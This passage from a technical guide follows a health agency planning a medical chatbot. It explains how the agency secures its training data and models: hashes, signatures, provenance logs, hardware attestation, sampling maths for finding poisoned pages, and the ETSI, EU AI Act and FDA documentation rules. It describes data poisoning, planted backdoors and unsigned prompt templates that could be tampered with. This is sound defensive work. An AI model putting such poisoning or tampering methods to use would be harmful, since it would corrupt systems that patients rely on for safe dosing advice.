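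| Hospital records | Doctors and clerks over many years; the hospital's data team during export | The hospital's data manager, for format and for deleted names | A signed list of files, and a contract | The hospital reports a break-in, or the files don't match the list |
| Contractor's answers | Workers, and anyone who has their passwords, until delivery | A pharmacist reads all answers on overdoses and dangerous combinations, and samples the rest | The labelling tool's log of who wrote what | Somebody hijacks an account, or a worker turns out to have used a chatbot |
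| Base model | The developer's staff, and everyone whose text they trained on, before release; the sharing site until download | The agency's engineers, through tests | The developer's signature and description of the model | The developer withdraws the version, or researchers report a backdoor |
| Synthetic answers | The generating model's provider, the engineer who writes the prompts, and the publishers of the pages it reads | A pharmacist, for a sample | The agency's own record of model version, prompts and source pages | Trust ends in the generating model or in a source page |

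The dates matter because a proof covers only the time after it was made. If the hospital signs its export in June, the signature can't show that a clerk typed the wrong diagnosis in 2019.

The web pages are the largest source and have the most writers, but there is almost no evidence that they can be trusted. *AI Data Security*, the May 2025 guidance from the NSA and other US, UK, Australian and New Zealand agencies, treats web-crawled data as especially risky because it has no trusted curator who might notice a malicious edit and no original version to compare it with.

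Synthetic data is easy to overrate because it reads well, follows the house style, and comes from the agency itself. But if the generating model copies a false dose from a supplement seller's page, that dose ends up in a folder labelled as the agency's own work. The model may also have been trained on bad data. The team therefore records the source page for every synthetic answer and trusts the answer no more than it trusts the page or the model.

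The last column of the table needs an action as well as a trigger. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a checkpoint that allows, quarantines or blocks each dataset or model based on the evidence about it. In their example, a downloaded model arrives without a signer's identity, in a file format that can run code when opened. The checkpoint quarantines the model and records what is missing. This is a position paper without measurements, but quarantine is a useful option for the agency. If the hospital reports a break-in, the data lead can set the records aside during the investigation instead of deciding immediately whether to delete them or keep using them.

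### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256. If the agency hashes a file in June and gets the same result in September, the file has not changed since June. This check works only if nobody has altered the stored hash, and an intruder who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the hash printed beside it.

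The NSA guidance recommends that dataset publishers attach a hash to every item, and that users check it on download and discard whatever fails. This is good protection against split-view poisoning, which can happen when a dataset is a list of web addresses and some of them have changed owners since someone compiled the list. It doesn't help the agency, which scrapes live pages and has no earlier hash to check against.

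The check also can't distinguish harmless edits from malicious ones. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that two texts with the same meaning and slightly different wording have quite different hashes, so a publisher who corrects a spelling mistake causes a mismatch just as an attacker who changes a dose does.

A Merkle tree can cover a whole dataset with one hash. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a program that hashes each item together with its identifier and label, then combines the hashes in pairs repeatedly until one remains. If an insider flips one label, the final hash changes, and the training program stops before it loads any data. Proving that one page belongs to a collection of 2 million takes only about 21 hashes, because 2 million is about 2^21.

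A digital signature links a hash to a person or organisation. The signer uses a private key to sign the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. The signature shows who vouched for the data, provided that nobody has stolen the private key and that the public key belongs to the named party. The NSA guidance recommends signing the original data and having whoever makes a later change sign the new version. Signing also guards against repudiation, since a worker who signed a batch of answers can't easily deny having submitted it.

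The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, now has a standard format for this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists every file in a release with its hash and signs the list, which can include datasets as well as the model's weights and settings. It describes a model that passes the check as "untampered and authentic", but this is true only from the moment of signing, so a model poisoned before then also passes.

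NVIDIA's and Google's model-sharing sites have adopted the format, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that although NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, checking the signatures on download is still manual. The signatures will not protect the agency unless it builds the check into its own pipeline.

Deciding whether to trust a signed release also requires checking what the signature covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights. This leaves out the templates that wrap a user's question before the model receives it, so an attacker can alter a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking the signature at the time of use prevents this attack.

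Compressed models have a similar gap, because the developer's signature doesn't cover them. Many people run a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and is usually made by someone other than the original developer. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models and found none with enough recorded information for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly. The file format has no place to record the software environment used to make the file. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings and then reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit, so better records would solve much of the problem. In the meantime, the agency should download the full release that the developer signed and do any compressing itself.

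Verifying data during training is practical. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents a system that checks data as it loads. On a CPU, verification took 41% of the time spent loading and preparing a set of small images, and 76% for a set of short texts. On a GPU, the shares fell to 13% and 5%. Loading and preparation are only part of a training run, so verification takes a smaller share of the whole run. The stored hashes added 5% to 6.5% to the size of the datasets. The system assumes that whoever signs the data is secure.

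### Provenance logs and content credentials

An append-only log is a record that people can add to but can't rewrite without others noticing, because each new state depends on the hashes of earlier entries. It shows that someone made an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but the entry may still be false and the log may be incomplete.

The NSA guidance recommends a signed, append-only database for training data. Anyone who crops a picture or edits a text adds the new version as a separate entry, with a note of the change. The training program checks the database's certificate before each run, and if the check fails, the team stops the run and audits the whole database. The guidance acknowledges that old material sometimes has to be deleted, which is difficult in an append-only database. For the hospital records, the agency can keep the records in ordinary storage, where it can delete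 them, and put only their hashes in the append-only database. It should add a random secret value to each record before hashing it. Otherwise somebody could guess a patient's details, hash the guess and see whether it matches.

The log is most useful for the contractor's answers. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes LIFEDATA, a system that keeps versions of a dataset together with the annotation work and information about the annotators. With records like these, the agency can remove one hijacked account's answers and keep the rest. If it also logs which version of the guidelines was used for each answer, it can find all the answers that followed a bad instruction.

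Content credentials are signed notes attached to a file that record where it came from and what somebody has done to it. They began with photographs and video, and *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, the coalition behind the standard, extends them to datasets and models. A text file has nowhere to embed the notes, so they go in a separate file. Credentials can cover the annotations and the division of data into training and test sets, since an attacker could tamper with either. A fine-tuned model's credentials list the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients, so the agency could trace its model back to a particular version of the answers.

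A valid credential shows that a particular signer gave this history for this file. The NSA guidance quotes a warning that this history alone can't show whether the content is "true". C2PA is less careful when it writes that a model trained on protected data and software can make "secure predictions", which follows only if the data was good before anyone protected it.

### Attesting to a processing step

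If the agency pays another company to fine-tune the model, it may need a way to check that the company used the data it received and nothing else. Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, and then sign a statement about the run, a process known as hardware-backed attestation. The statement can establish that a program with a certain hash took in data with a certain hash and produced a certain output.

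*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses it to connect the steps of a project. The system hashes everything that enters or leaves a step, and the signed record of each step includes the hashes of the records behind its inputs. An append-only log of these records lets an outsider trace a model back to its data. In preliminary tests on two fine-tuning projects, the system added less than 8% overhead to training. Users must still trust the processor's maker, whoever runs the log and the people who check it. The system doesn't cover physical attacks on the machines, or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

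The same hardware can provide evidence for parts of a datasheet, so a customer doesn't have to rely on the supplier's word. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) points out that model cards, the equivalent documents for models, also depend on honest distributors. (The section on audits covers how accurate these documents are in practice.) In *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), a sealed-off program calculates a property of the dataset, such as the proportion of women, and signs the result together with the dataset's hash. A customer can then check the figure without seeing the data, which would suit the hospital.

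Duddu and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.36% to 2.05% for dataset properties and at most 0.32% for training. Their baseline was the same work already running inside the sealed-off environment, so these figures exclude the overhead of moving it there. Their largest model had about 15 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They acknowledge that attestation guarantees that a computation took place, but not that its result is correct, so a program with a bug could still count the women in a dataset wrongly. Labelling by specialists isn't a computation, so a claim that it happened needs an outside certifier whom the customer already trusts.

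A newer system, described in Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026), works at a larger scale. It records a fingerprint of the model before and after each update, along with a hash of the data used, and reruns a random selection of updates to catch cheating. Someone with access to the model and the data can then check whether a particular item was in the training run. Training a model with 2 billion parameters this way took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The agency could use this system to check that the fine-tuning company had not trained the model on the test questions. The fast version assumes that the company can't tamper with disguised signing software running on its own machines, which is a weaker basis for trust than a proof.

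Even a perfect record of training does not establish what data the model was trained on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims" about the data.

### Certificates that data is free of known compromise

The simplest way to get a claim about a dataset's integrity is to ask the supplier. The NSA and its partners advise data users to "strongly consider requiring a formal certification" from anyone who provides a dataset or model, attesting that the supplier's systems are free from known compromised data.

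A supplier can honestly certify that a dataset contains no known poisoned data without ever having looked for any. A supplier that looks hard will probably find a few doubtful items and may hesitate to sign. A buyer who prefers certified suppliers could therefore end up favoring those that don't look.

The guidance sets a higher standard for people who compile datasets from the web. It says they should certify, to the best of their ability, that the dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. Nobody can honestly promise this about 2 million pages, and the guidance later says that filtering out bad data at this scale is a "best-effort endeavor" and that prescribing precise methods is currently impractical.

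The certificates would also cover only about 50,000 of the roughly 2,050,000 items the agency plans to collect, and those are the items whose origin it already knows best. They come from the hospital and the contractor, which have contracts with the agency and would presumably sign. The web publishers have no such contract, and the developer of a free model has little reason to make promises to people who download it.

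Still, the advice is worth following where there is a contract. A signed certificate makes a named organisation answerable, and the agency can attach a duty to report later discoveries. But the agency should ask for a more specific certificate. Elsewhere the NSA guidance suggests that curators and model providers attest to their filtering methods and supply evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. The contractor's certificate could give the hash of the delivered file, the checks staff carried out, how many answers they rejected, and what they didn't check. The contractor could lie about this too, but an investigator can establish whether somebody ran a check in March much more easily than what the contractor "knew".

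### How many pages somebody has to read

Suppose a supplement seller publishes a page recommending twice the safe dose of a medicine, and the scraper copies it. The agency hashes the page at once, an engineer signs the hash, and the log records the date and the address. The page's content credentials correctly name the seller as its author. A sealed-off program then attests that the cleaning job only removed duplicates, and the seller certifies that it knows of no compromised data on its site. All of these proofs are correct, but the page in the dataset still recommends an unsafe dose.

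Most of these checks compare the data with an earlier copy or link it to a person or program, and the certificate records what the supplier knows. None compares the page with the facts about the medicine, so someone who knows those facts has to read it. Since nobody can read 2 million pages, people usually spot-check them.

Suppose that k of N pages are poisoned and a pharmacist reads n pages at random. The chance that any one of them is clean is 1 − k/N. The chance that all n are clean is about (1 − k/N)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one poisoned page is about

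1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

The formula is approximate because it allows for the pharmacist drawing the same page twice. Liu and Tsai give the exact version, 1 − C(N − k, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They also note that the chance is at least 1 − e^(−nk/N) and at most nk/N.

In experiments that a later section describes, researchers have planted backdoors with about 250 documents. With k = 250 and N = 2,000,000, the pharmacist has about a 12% chance of finding any poison by reading 1,000 pages. A 95% chance requires reading about 24,000 pages. At two minutes a page, that takes 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work.

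This assumes the pharmacist recognises poison on sight. A false dose is fairly easy to spot, but a backdoor might be an odd phrase in an otherwise accurate article. If the pharmacist recognises only a fraction r of the poisoned pages, rk replaces k in the formula, and the results get much worse.

| Pages read | Hours at two minutes each | Chance if the reader recognises all poison | Chance if the reader recognises half | Chance if the reader recognises a tenth |
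|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 | 12% | 6% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 167 | 46% | 27% | 6% |
| 24,000 | 800 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 48,000 | 1,600 | over 99% | 95% | 45% |

If the reader can't recognise the poison at all, the chance is zero however many pages they read.

A clean sample is weak evidence that a collection is safe. If the pharmacist reads 1,000 pages and finds nothing wrong, the agency can be 95% confident only that the collection contains fewer than about 6,000 poisoned pages, again assuming that the pharmacist recognizes every poisoned page in the sample. That limit is 24 times the number of pages the attacker in the example needs.

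Liu and Tsai reach the same conclusion about checking parts of a model file, where a computer recalculates each part and can reliably recognize a changed one. The number of parts to check grows in proportion to N/k, the total number of parts divided by the number altered, so a spot check is weakest against an attacker who changes very little. They recommend checking everything where possible. Hashes make that practical for a model file, but a pharmacist can't check every article.

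The trust model can reduce the number of pages the pharmacist has to read. Imagine that the 2 million pages come from 400 sites with 5,000 pages each, and that all 250 poisoned pages are on one site. One page in 20 on that site is poisoned, so reading 59 of its pages at random gives a 95% chance of finding one. Reading 59 pages from every site takes 23,600 pages, almost as many as a random sample of the whole collection would need for the same chance. But if the trust model shows that only 20 of the sites have changed owners recently or publish articles from outsiders, and the poisoned site is one of those, then 1,180 pages are enough. The same number of pages drawn from the whole collection would give a chance of about 14%. This works only if the team is right about which sites are risky, so the team should keep some of the pharmacist's time for the other 380.

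Another option is to compare sources with each other. The NSA guidance suggests accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, because an attacker would then have to poison many of them. It describes this as safer than deciding which sites to trust case by case. The method is less reliable for medicines, since health sites copy from one another and a single error can appear on 50 of them. The approved leaflets are a better reference. A program could compare every dose on every page with the relevant leaflet and send the mismatches to the pharmacist. This would check the whole collection for wrong doses, the kind of error most likely to kill somebody, but it would not protect against backdoors.

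The agency could also collect less data. The NSA guidance recommends against using web-crawled data if an organisation lacks the resources to check it, at least until there are better ways to establish trust. If the agency took 60,000 pages from its most reliable sites instead of 2 million, and an attacker still managed to plant 250, checking about 720 pages would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This would take a pharmacist 24 hours. The model might cover rare medicines less well, and the team would have to weigh that against being able to check the training data.

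## Planning documents that standards and laws require, and the decisions they feed

The health agency now has a threat register and a trust model, but most of the people who will need them weren't at the planning sessions. A contract manager will negotiate with the hospital, an engineer will write the release tests, and somebody on night duty will take the first call about a wrong dose. They can act on the planners' decisions only if those decisions are recorded in documents they already use.

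### The documents and who reads them

Standards and laws on AI security require roughly eight planning documents. Their names vary, and a small team might keep several of them in one spreadsheet. The health agency chose the owners listed below.

| Document | What it contains | Owner | Who reads it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Data flow diagram, trust boundaries, adversaries and assumptions | Security engineer | Developers who change the design; outside testers |
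| Threat register | Each threat, with its severity, response, owner and status | Project lead | Whoever approves the release; staff who handle incidents |
| Asset inventory | Datasets, labels, models, prompts, keys and design documents, and which depend on which | Pipeline engineer | Staff who restore the system after an attack |
| Datasheet | A dataset's origin, contents, collection, labelling and intended uses | Data lead | Engineers who train the model; auditors; other teams that want the data |
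| Data acquisition rules | Which sources the team may use, and which checks and records must come with the data | Data lead | Buyers, and engineers who write scrapers |
| Supplier assessment | What a supplier can reach, how it protects it, and what it must report | Contract manager | Lawyers at renewal; staff who handle incidents |
| Bill of materials | Name, version, supplier and hash of every component | Pipeline engineer | Programs that search for faulty components; customers; regulators |
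| Impact assessment | Who the system could harm, how badly, and what the agency will do about it | Privacy officer | Regulators; managers who decide whether to launch |

The trust model isn't on this list because none of the rules discussed below requires one by that name. Its contents end up in the acquisition rules, the datasheets and the supplier assessments, so a team that wants a single record of everything it relies on has to compile one itself.

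The bill of materials is read mainly by programs. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* defines the machine learning version as a catalogue of models, datasets, parameters and training configurations. CycloneDX and SPDX, two open formats originally for software inventories, now have fields for models and datasets. If the developer of the agency's base model withdraws a version, a program can search the bills of all the agency's projects and list the projects that use that version.

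A bill of materials would normally list the 2 million scraped pages as one component with one hash. It can show that the agency trained on the June snapshot, but the agency needs the scraper's log to check whether that snapshot includes a particular website. The bill is mostly blank during planning, but it is still worth starting then because the blank supplier fields show which decisions the agency has yet to make.

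### Two threats, from the register to an incident

Rows M1 and M5 of the register each lead to a series of later decisions.

| Later decision | M1: false advice on a scraped site | M5: hijacked contractor account |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for acquiring data | The scraper takes only articles from approved sites, and records each page's address, time and hash | The contract requires a separate login for each worker, a log with each delivery, and notice of a break-in within 24 hours |
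| Design choice | The page store groups pages by site and keeps dated copies, so an engineer can remove one site | The answer store tags each answer with the account that wrote it and the version of the guidelines |
| Test case | An engineer puts 20 false doses into a copy of the page store and counts how many the comparison with the leaflets finds | The contract manager slips 20 dangerous answers into a batch and counts how many the pharmacist catches |
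| Release condition | No dose mismatch remains unexplained, and the team has rehearsed removing a site and retraining | The pharmacist has read every answer on overdoses and dangerous combinations, and the contractor has no open account investigation |
| Monitoring alarm | An approved web address changes owner, or the model starts recommending a product that no leaflet mentions | An account logs in from a new country, or submits answers faster than anybody could write them |
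| Step in incident response | Search the log for the site, set its pages aside and retrain without them | Suspend the account, set its answers aside and find out which models learned from them |

Suppose that four months after launch, a newspaper reports that a supplement seller bought one of the approved sites on 3 March and changed the doses on its pages. The data lead checks the scraper's log. If the scraper visited on 10 February, the agency copied the pages before the sale, so the model wasn't trained on the altered versions. If it visited on 20 March, the lead knows which 5,000 pages to set aside, and the website can show only the approved leaflets while the team retrains the model.

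Now suppose that nobody wrote row M1. Nobody told the scraper to record addresses or times, and the AI agent that tidies the pages may have deleted any addresses in the text as clutter. The agency knows that it scraped the site, but not whether it did so before or after the sale. Looking at the site today doesn't help, because the new owner has changed it. Unless a web archive has the right copies, the agency must either keep running a model that may have learned false doses or take it down and scrape everything again. Recording an address and a time would have taken only about 100 bytes per page, or 200 megabytes for the whole collection.

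The loss from a missing M5 is easier to measure in hours. If 40 workers wrote 250 answers each and the contractor reports one hijacked account, the tags let the pharmacist reread only that account's 250 answers, which takes about eight hours at two minutes each. Without the tags, all 10,000 answers are suspect, and rereading them takes about 333 hours.

This example favors the register, since it is easy to invent cases where a warning proves right. Many engineers would log web addresses out of habit and would have learned nothing new from M1. The register probably matters more for decisions that fall between two people's jobs. For example, the lawyer writing a contract might not think to ask for notice of a hijacked account, while an engineer might.

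The agency also puts the row number beside each later decision, so that "M1" appears in the scraper's settings, the test's name and the alarm's text. Otherwise, an engineer who finds a slow weekly check of who owns 400 web addresses may not know why it exists and may delete it.

### What ETSI's standard requires

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice on AI security and commissioned Sotiropoulos to write the guide to it. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025. In December 2025, ETSI adopted a revised version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as European Standard EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

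The standard has 13 principles, covering design to disposal, and each contains numbered provisions. Provisions that use "shall" are requirements, while those that use "should" are recommendations that an organisation can decline and still claim to meet the standard. Six provisions are the most relevant to planning.

| Provision | What the organisation does | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-1 | When deciding whether to create the system, assesses and documents the need for it, its security risks and the planned responses | Shall |
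| 5.1.3-1 | Analyses threats and manages risks; reviews the threat model regularly and covers data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference | Shall for the analysis; should for the reviews and the named attacks |
| 5.1.3-2 | Tells the system's operators about threats that its developers can't resolve, and the operators tell the users | Shall; should for detailed descriptions and advice |
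| 5.2.1-1 | Keeps a comprehensive inventory of assets and how they connect | Shall |
| 5.2.3-2 | Justifies in writing its use of any model or component with poor documentation or security | Shall |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | Records at least the source of training data, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection | Should |

Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends that developers record the address public data came from and the time they obtained it. That record would have solved the agency's problem in the newspaper example, and ETSI recommends it for the same reason, so that developers can check whether a reported poisoning attack affects their data. According to the parent provision, people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. But that provision requires developers to document only how they obtained public data, where it came from and how they use it, and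 a sentence such as "we scraped 400 health sites in the spring" might be enough. Developers need the address and time to check for a reported attack, so planners should treat the recommendation as a requirement.

ETSI assigns duties by role, so some provisions apply to the agency twice, once as a developer because it adapts a model and once as a system operator because it runs the result. Whoever controls permissions for the data and protects its integrity is a data custodian. If the custodian works for the developer, the developer has to include them in discussions about what data the system needs. The agency's data lead is a custodian and was already in those discussions, but at many companies the person who controls the data first hears about a project when someone asks for a copy of the data.

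As operator, the agency must now tell the public about the unresolved backdoor risk that the medical director accepted in row M3, but it isn't clear what a patient with a question about ibuprofen can do with that information. The provision also recommends advising users what to do about the threat, and the agency could do this usefully with a notice such as "check any dose against the leaflet shown below".

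The duty to communicate makes more sense between organisations. If the agency lends its model to a hospital, the hospital needs to know about M3 before it can make its own threat model. ETSI also recommends that operators get assurance that an outside party can manage the risks it has taken on. This addresses the worry about silently transferred risks. Under M5, the agency would check that the contractor can secure its accounts, as well as writing that duty into the contract.

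The base model is also the component that most obviously needs a written justification. Its developer has published a description of the model but not the training data, and the standard doesn't define what counts as well documented. The agency can reuse the director's reason for accepting M3, which was cost, and add that the alternatives disclose no more. ETSI then requires a risk assessment and controls for the component. It also requires the agency to rerun evaluations itself on any released model it plans to use, rather than copy the developer's scores.

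### Deciding whether to build at all

The UK guide shows how an organisation might meet provision 5.1.2-1. Sotiropoulos works through four kinds of project, one of which includes a hospital chatbot that gives general health advice and books appointments. For a simple job such as summarising text, the guide suggests checking whether a task-specific algorithm would be more suitable than a large language model, which adds complexity and risk.

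The health agency never asked this question, because its proposal began with a language model. A search box over the approved leaflets would answer many of the public's questions about doses. It would need no scraped pages, contractor or AI agent, so most of the entries in the register would no longer apply. The agency may still prefer a language model, because people rarely phrase a question the way a leaflet does. The standard requires the agency to write that reason down before it builds anything.

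Under the guide, the organisation then records the sensitivity and expected volume of its data, the systems the model will connect to, and the model's complexity and number of parameters. For a chatbot, it also records the legal and reputational risk of misleading answers. According to the guide, fine-tuning someone else's model may mean sharing sensitive data with the provider. If the agency hires a company to do the fine-tuning, that company would receive the hospital's records, and nobody has asked the hospital about this.

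Both the code and the standard often use the word "regularly". The guide interprets it according to risk, from continuous or daily action where the risk is high to quarterly or annual action where it is low. The agency could check weekly who owns the approved web addresses and review the whole threat model twice a year. ETSI also calls for a review when a new setting or configuration option creates a security risk, a trigger the agency's list lacked.

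### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires the most documentation for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside approval under the laws listed in Annex I, such as those for medical devices.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them in 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Four parts of the Act matter most for planning data and documents:

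- Article 10 covers data. In the European Commission's online edition, *Article 10* requires practices for managing training, validation and testing data. They cover design choices, the origin of the data, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, labelling and cleaning, assumptions about what the data measures, possible biases, and gaps.
- Article 11 covers timing. Under *Article 11*, a provider must write the technical documentation before it sells the system or puts it into service, and must keep it up to date.
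- Annex IV lists the contents of that documentation. *Annex IV* asks for datasheets that describe the training data's provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning. It also asks how the provider used other people's models, why it made its main design choices, and for test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.
- Article 15 covers attacks. *Article 15* requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with pre-trained components.

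None of these four requires a threat model by name. Annex IV's only entry on security is "cybersecurity measures put in place", though it also requires a description of the provider's risk management system. A provider could list encryption, access controls and backups without saying what they are meant to stop. Article 15 makes this harder, because a provider that has taken no measures against data poisoning may have to explain why none were appropriate, which is difficult without having worked out who could poison the data.

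The Act also allows providers to leave all the documentation until the end, since it is due only by the day of sale. In practice this would be a mistake, because Annex IV requires providers to describe how they obtained and selected their data and which assumptions they made, and people forget these details within months. A provider that starts writing in the last few weeks will have to guess. Templates such as those in *TechOps* (2025), which cover the Act's technical documentation, can help a team see early what it will have to record.

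The delay gives companies an incentive to launch early. If a company sells the first unit of a system before the new dates, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. That passage of the amending law doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change. A company planning a system now could launch in mid-2027 and skip the datasheets, but it would be relying on never having to change the system much. Machine learning systems usually do change, and by the time this one does, the records of its original data may be gone.

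The amended Act requires a provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools, services or components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider will get. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The developer of an open-weight language model could therefore have to answer questions about it from the builder of a high-risk system, though it's unclear how somebody who merely downloads the model would get such an agreement. The list of supplies doesn't mention datasets. The contractor's answer-writing is a service, but a company that only sells data might argue that the rule doesn't apply to it, so a buyer should put the duty in the contract.

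The law also lets organisations that must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights refer to or reuse their data protection impact assessment. Small and mid-sized companies will be able to use a simplified form for Annex IV. Whether the health agency has any of these duties depends largely on whether its assistant counts as a medical device. Giving general information about medicines probably doesn't make it one, but advising on a particular patient's dose might.

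ETSI has mapped its standard to the AI Act and to NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), so a team can use the same records for more than one purpose. ETSI also promises lower compliance costs in the article but gives no figures. Following the standard doesn't prove that a provider complies with the Act. Under Annex IV, a provider that uses only standards the EU hasn't formally listed for this purpose must describe its solutions in detail.

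### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration has a longer history with threat models, and it paid for the playbook that features the ankle monitor. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a June 2025 version on 3 February, recommends that companies include threat modelling in the documents they submit when applying to sell a device. The guidance is labelled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations", so it does not itself require a threat model, although it is often said that the agency demands one from every maker of a connected device.

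The bill of materials has a firmer basis because Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires one for "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet. Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA finalizes 2026 premarket cybersecurity guidance* (2026), from a company that sells help with these applications, explains that the bill must name each component, version and supplier, with no rows marked "TBD". Blank rows are useful during planning but need to be filled before submission. The company also tells its clients that the threat model "must be traceable" to design controls and to the security risk file. "Must" is too strong for a nonbinding recommendation, but the health agency follows the same practice when it writes "M1" beside a test.

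A recommendation can still be hard to refuse when it comes from the regulator that decides whether a product goes on sale. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in the regulator's security questions about devices that use machine learning, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. The questions concern data management, data poisoning and access to personal data. Some companies received them about products that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port. The firm has a financial interest in manufacturers' worry about these questions, but it also sees letters that outsiders don't. A manufacturer that considered poisoning when it chose its data can use its existing records to answer questions about it.

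The threat model also has to describe where people will use the device. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, gives examples of other equipment in a hospital or home that an intruder might use to reach the device, such as Wi-Fi routers, phones and other monitors. A manufacturer can list most of these before writing any software.

The FDA's AI-specific guidance is less settled. In January 2025 the agency published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which is marked "Not for Implementation" and includes an example model card in an appendix. Blue Goat Cyber still described it as a draft on 22 October 2026, and the FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its publishing agenda. A company planning an AI device today can use the draft to anticipate the FDA's questions, but should not treat it as a list of duties.

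### Paperwork, and tests of whether anyone uses it

An engineer who has been through a few audits may object that these rules just produce paperwork. A company can buy a template, have a consultant fill it in the week before the inspection and never open it again. Most of the rules above require an organisation to document something, and a document written for the inspector meets that requirement nearly as well as one the team uses every day. It may even look better, because a working register contains corrections and overdue items. The time spent writing it could have been spent reading scraped pages.

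The best reply is that an assessor can test whether people use a document, as well as whether it exists. In January 2026, according to Wired-Gov, ETSI was still developing TS 104 216, a companion specification on how to evaluate systems against EN 304 223. ETSI therefore adopted the requirements before it had finished the tests for them. The UK guide deliberately does not explain how to verify each provision, on the grounds that standards bodies have their own process for this. It also lists ISO/IEC 27090, international guidance on security threats to AI, as a draft.

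A test of use can be quite simple. At the health agency, an assessor could:

- pick a row of the register and ask for the test, the alarm and the contract clause that follow from it;
- ask the engineer on night duty, without warning, what to do if the contractor reports a hijacked account;
- invent a newspaper report about one of the 400 sites and time how long the team takes to say whether the model learned from it;
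- take pages from the training set at random and ask for the address and time of each.

Random sampling works much better here than it did for finding poison, because a team with poor records will usually have thousands of pages without an address. If an assessor draws 300 pages and every one has its address and time, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of pages in the collection lack either (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%). A program can check this in seconds, and can also compare the stored hashes with the pages.

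In January, ETSI (2026) launched TS 104 008, a specification for automated and continuing assessment of AI systems, because a one-day audit soon goes out of date when a system keeps learning from new data. Automated assessment can be repeated every time the team retrains, so the team would not have to rely on a template that a consultant fills in once a year. It would also save the team some writing, because it can use records that the scraper and the labelling tool produce automatically. Those records take less work to produce than a description written afterwards, and they are harder to fake.

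Automated tests like these can confirm that M3 has a severity, an owner and a date, but they can't establish that the register is good. They can't show that a likelihood of 1 was a sensible score for a backdoor, or detect a threat that nobody wrote down. To look for missing threats, the assessor would have to ask somebody else to list threats from the same diagram and compare the two lists, and a difference might only mean that the second person was wrong.

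## Case studies of threat modelling methods for machine learning

The health agency's team used ordinary STRIDE and added its own list of adversaries. Methods designed for machine learning differ on where a team should start. With some, the team starts with the project's assets and works out how each one could fail. With others, it starts with known attacks and looks for places where they would work, or goes through a ready-made list of risks. The starting point affects which threats to data a team is likely to notice and how much work it has to repeat when plans change. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from case studies by the people who devised them.

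### STRIDE-AI: how each dataset could fail

*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) adapts the safety engineering practice of listing the ways each part of a product could fail. The analyst states which security properties the system should have, surveys its assets, selects the relevant ones, identifies the threats to them, and checks whether known attacks could carry out those threats.

The main change from ordinary STRIDE is in how the analyst identifies threats. Each type of asset comes with a list of properties it needs, and the loss of each property corresponds to one STRIDE category. A loss of integrity is tampering, for example, and a loss of authenticity is spoofing. The entries for data that exists before a model is in use are roughly these:

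| Data asset | How it can fail | Threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Planners ignore the setting, the law or the severity of a leak | Denial of service |
| Raw data | The sample doesn't represent what the model is for | Spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege |
| Labelled data | Someone deletes items, adds false ones or changes labels | Spoofing, tampering |
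| Validation data, which helps decide when to stop training | One altered item may end training too early | Tampering, denial of service |
| Augmented data, which a program generates to add variety | The new items are inconsistent with the originals | Tampering, denial of service |
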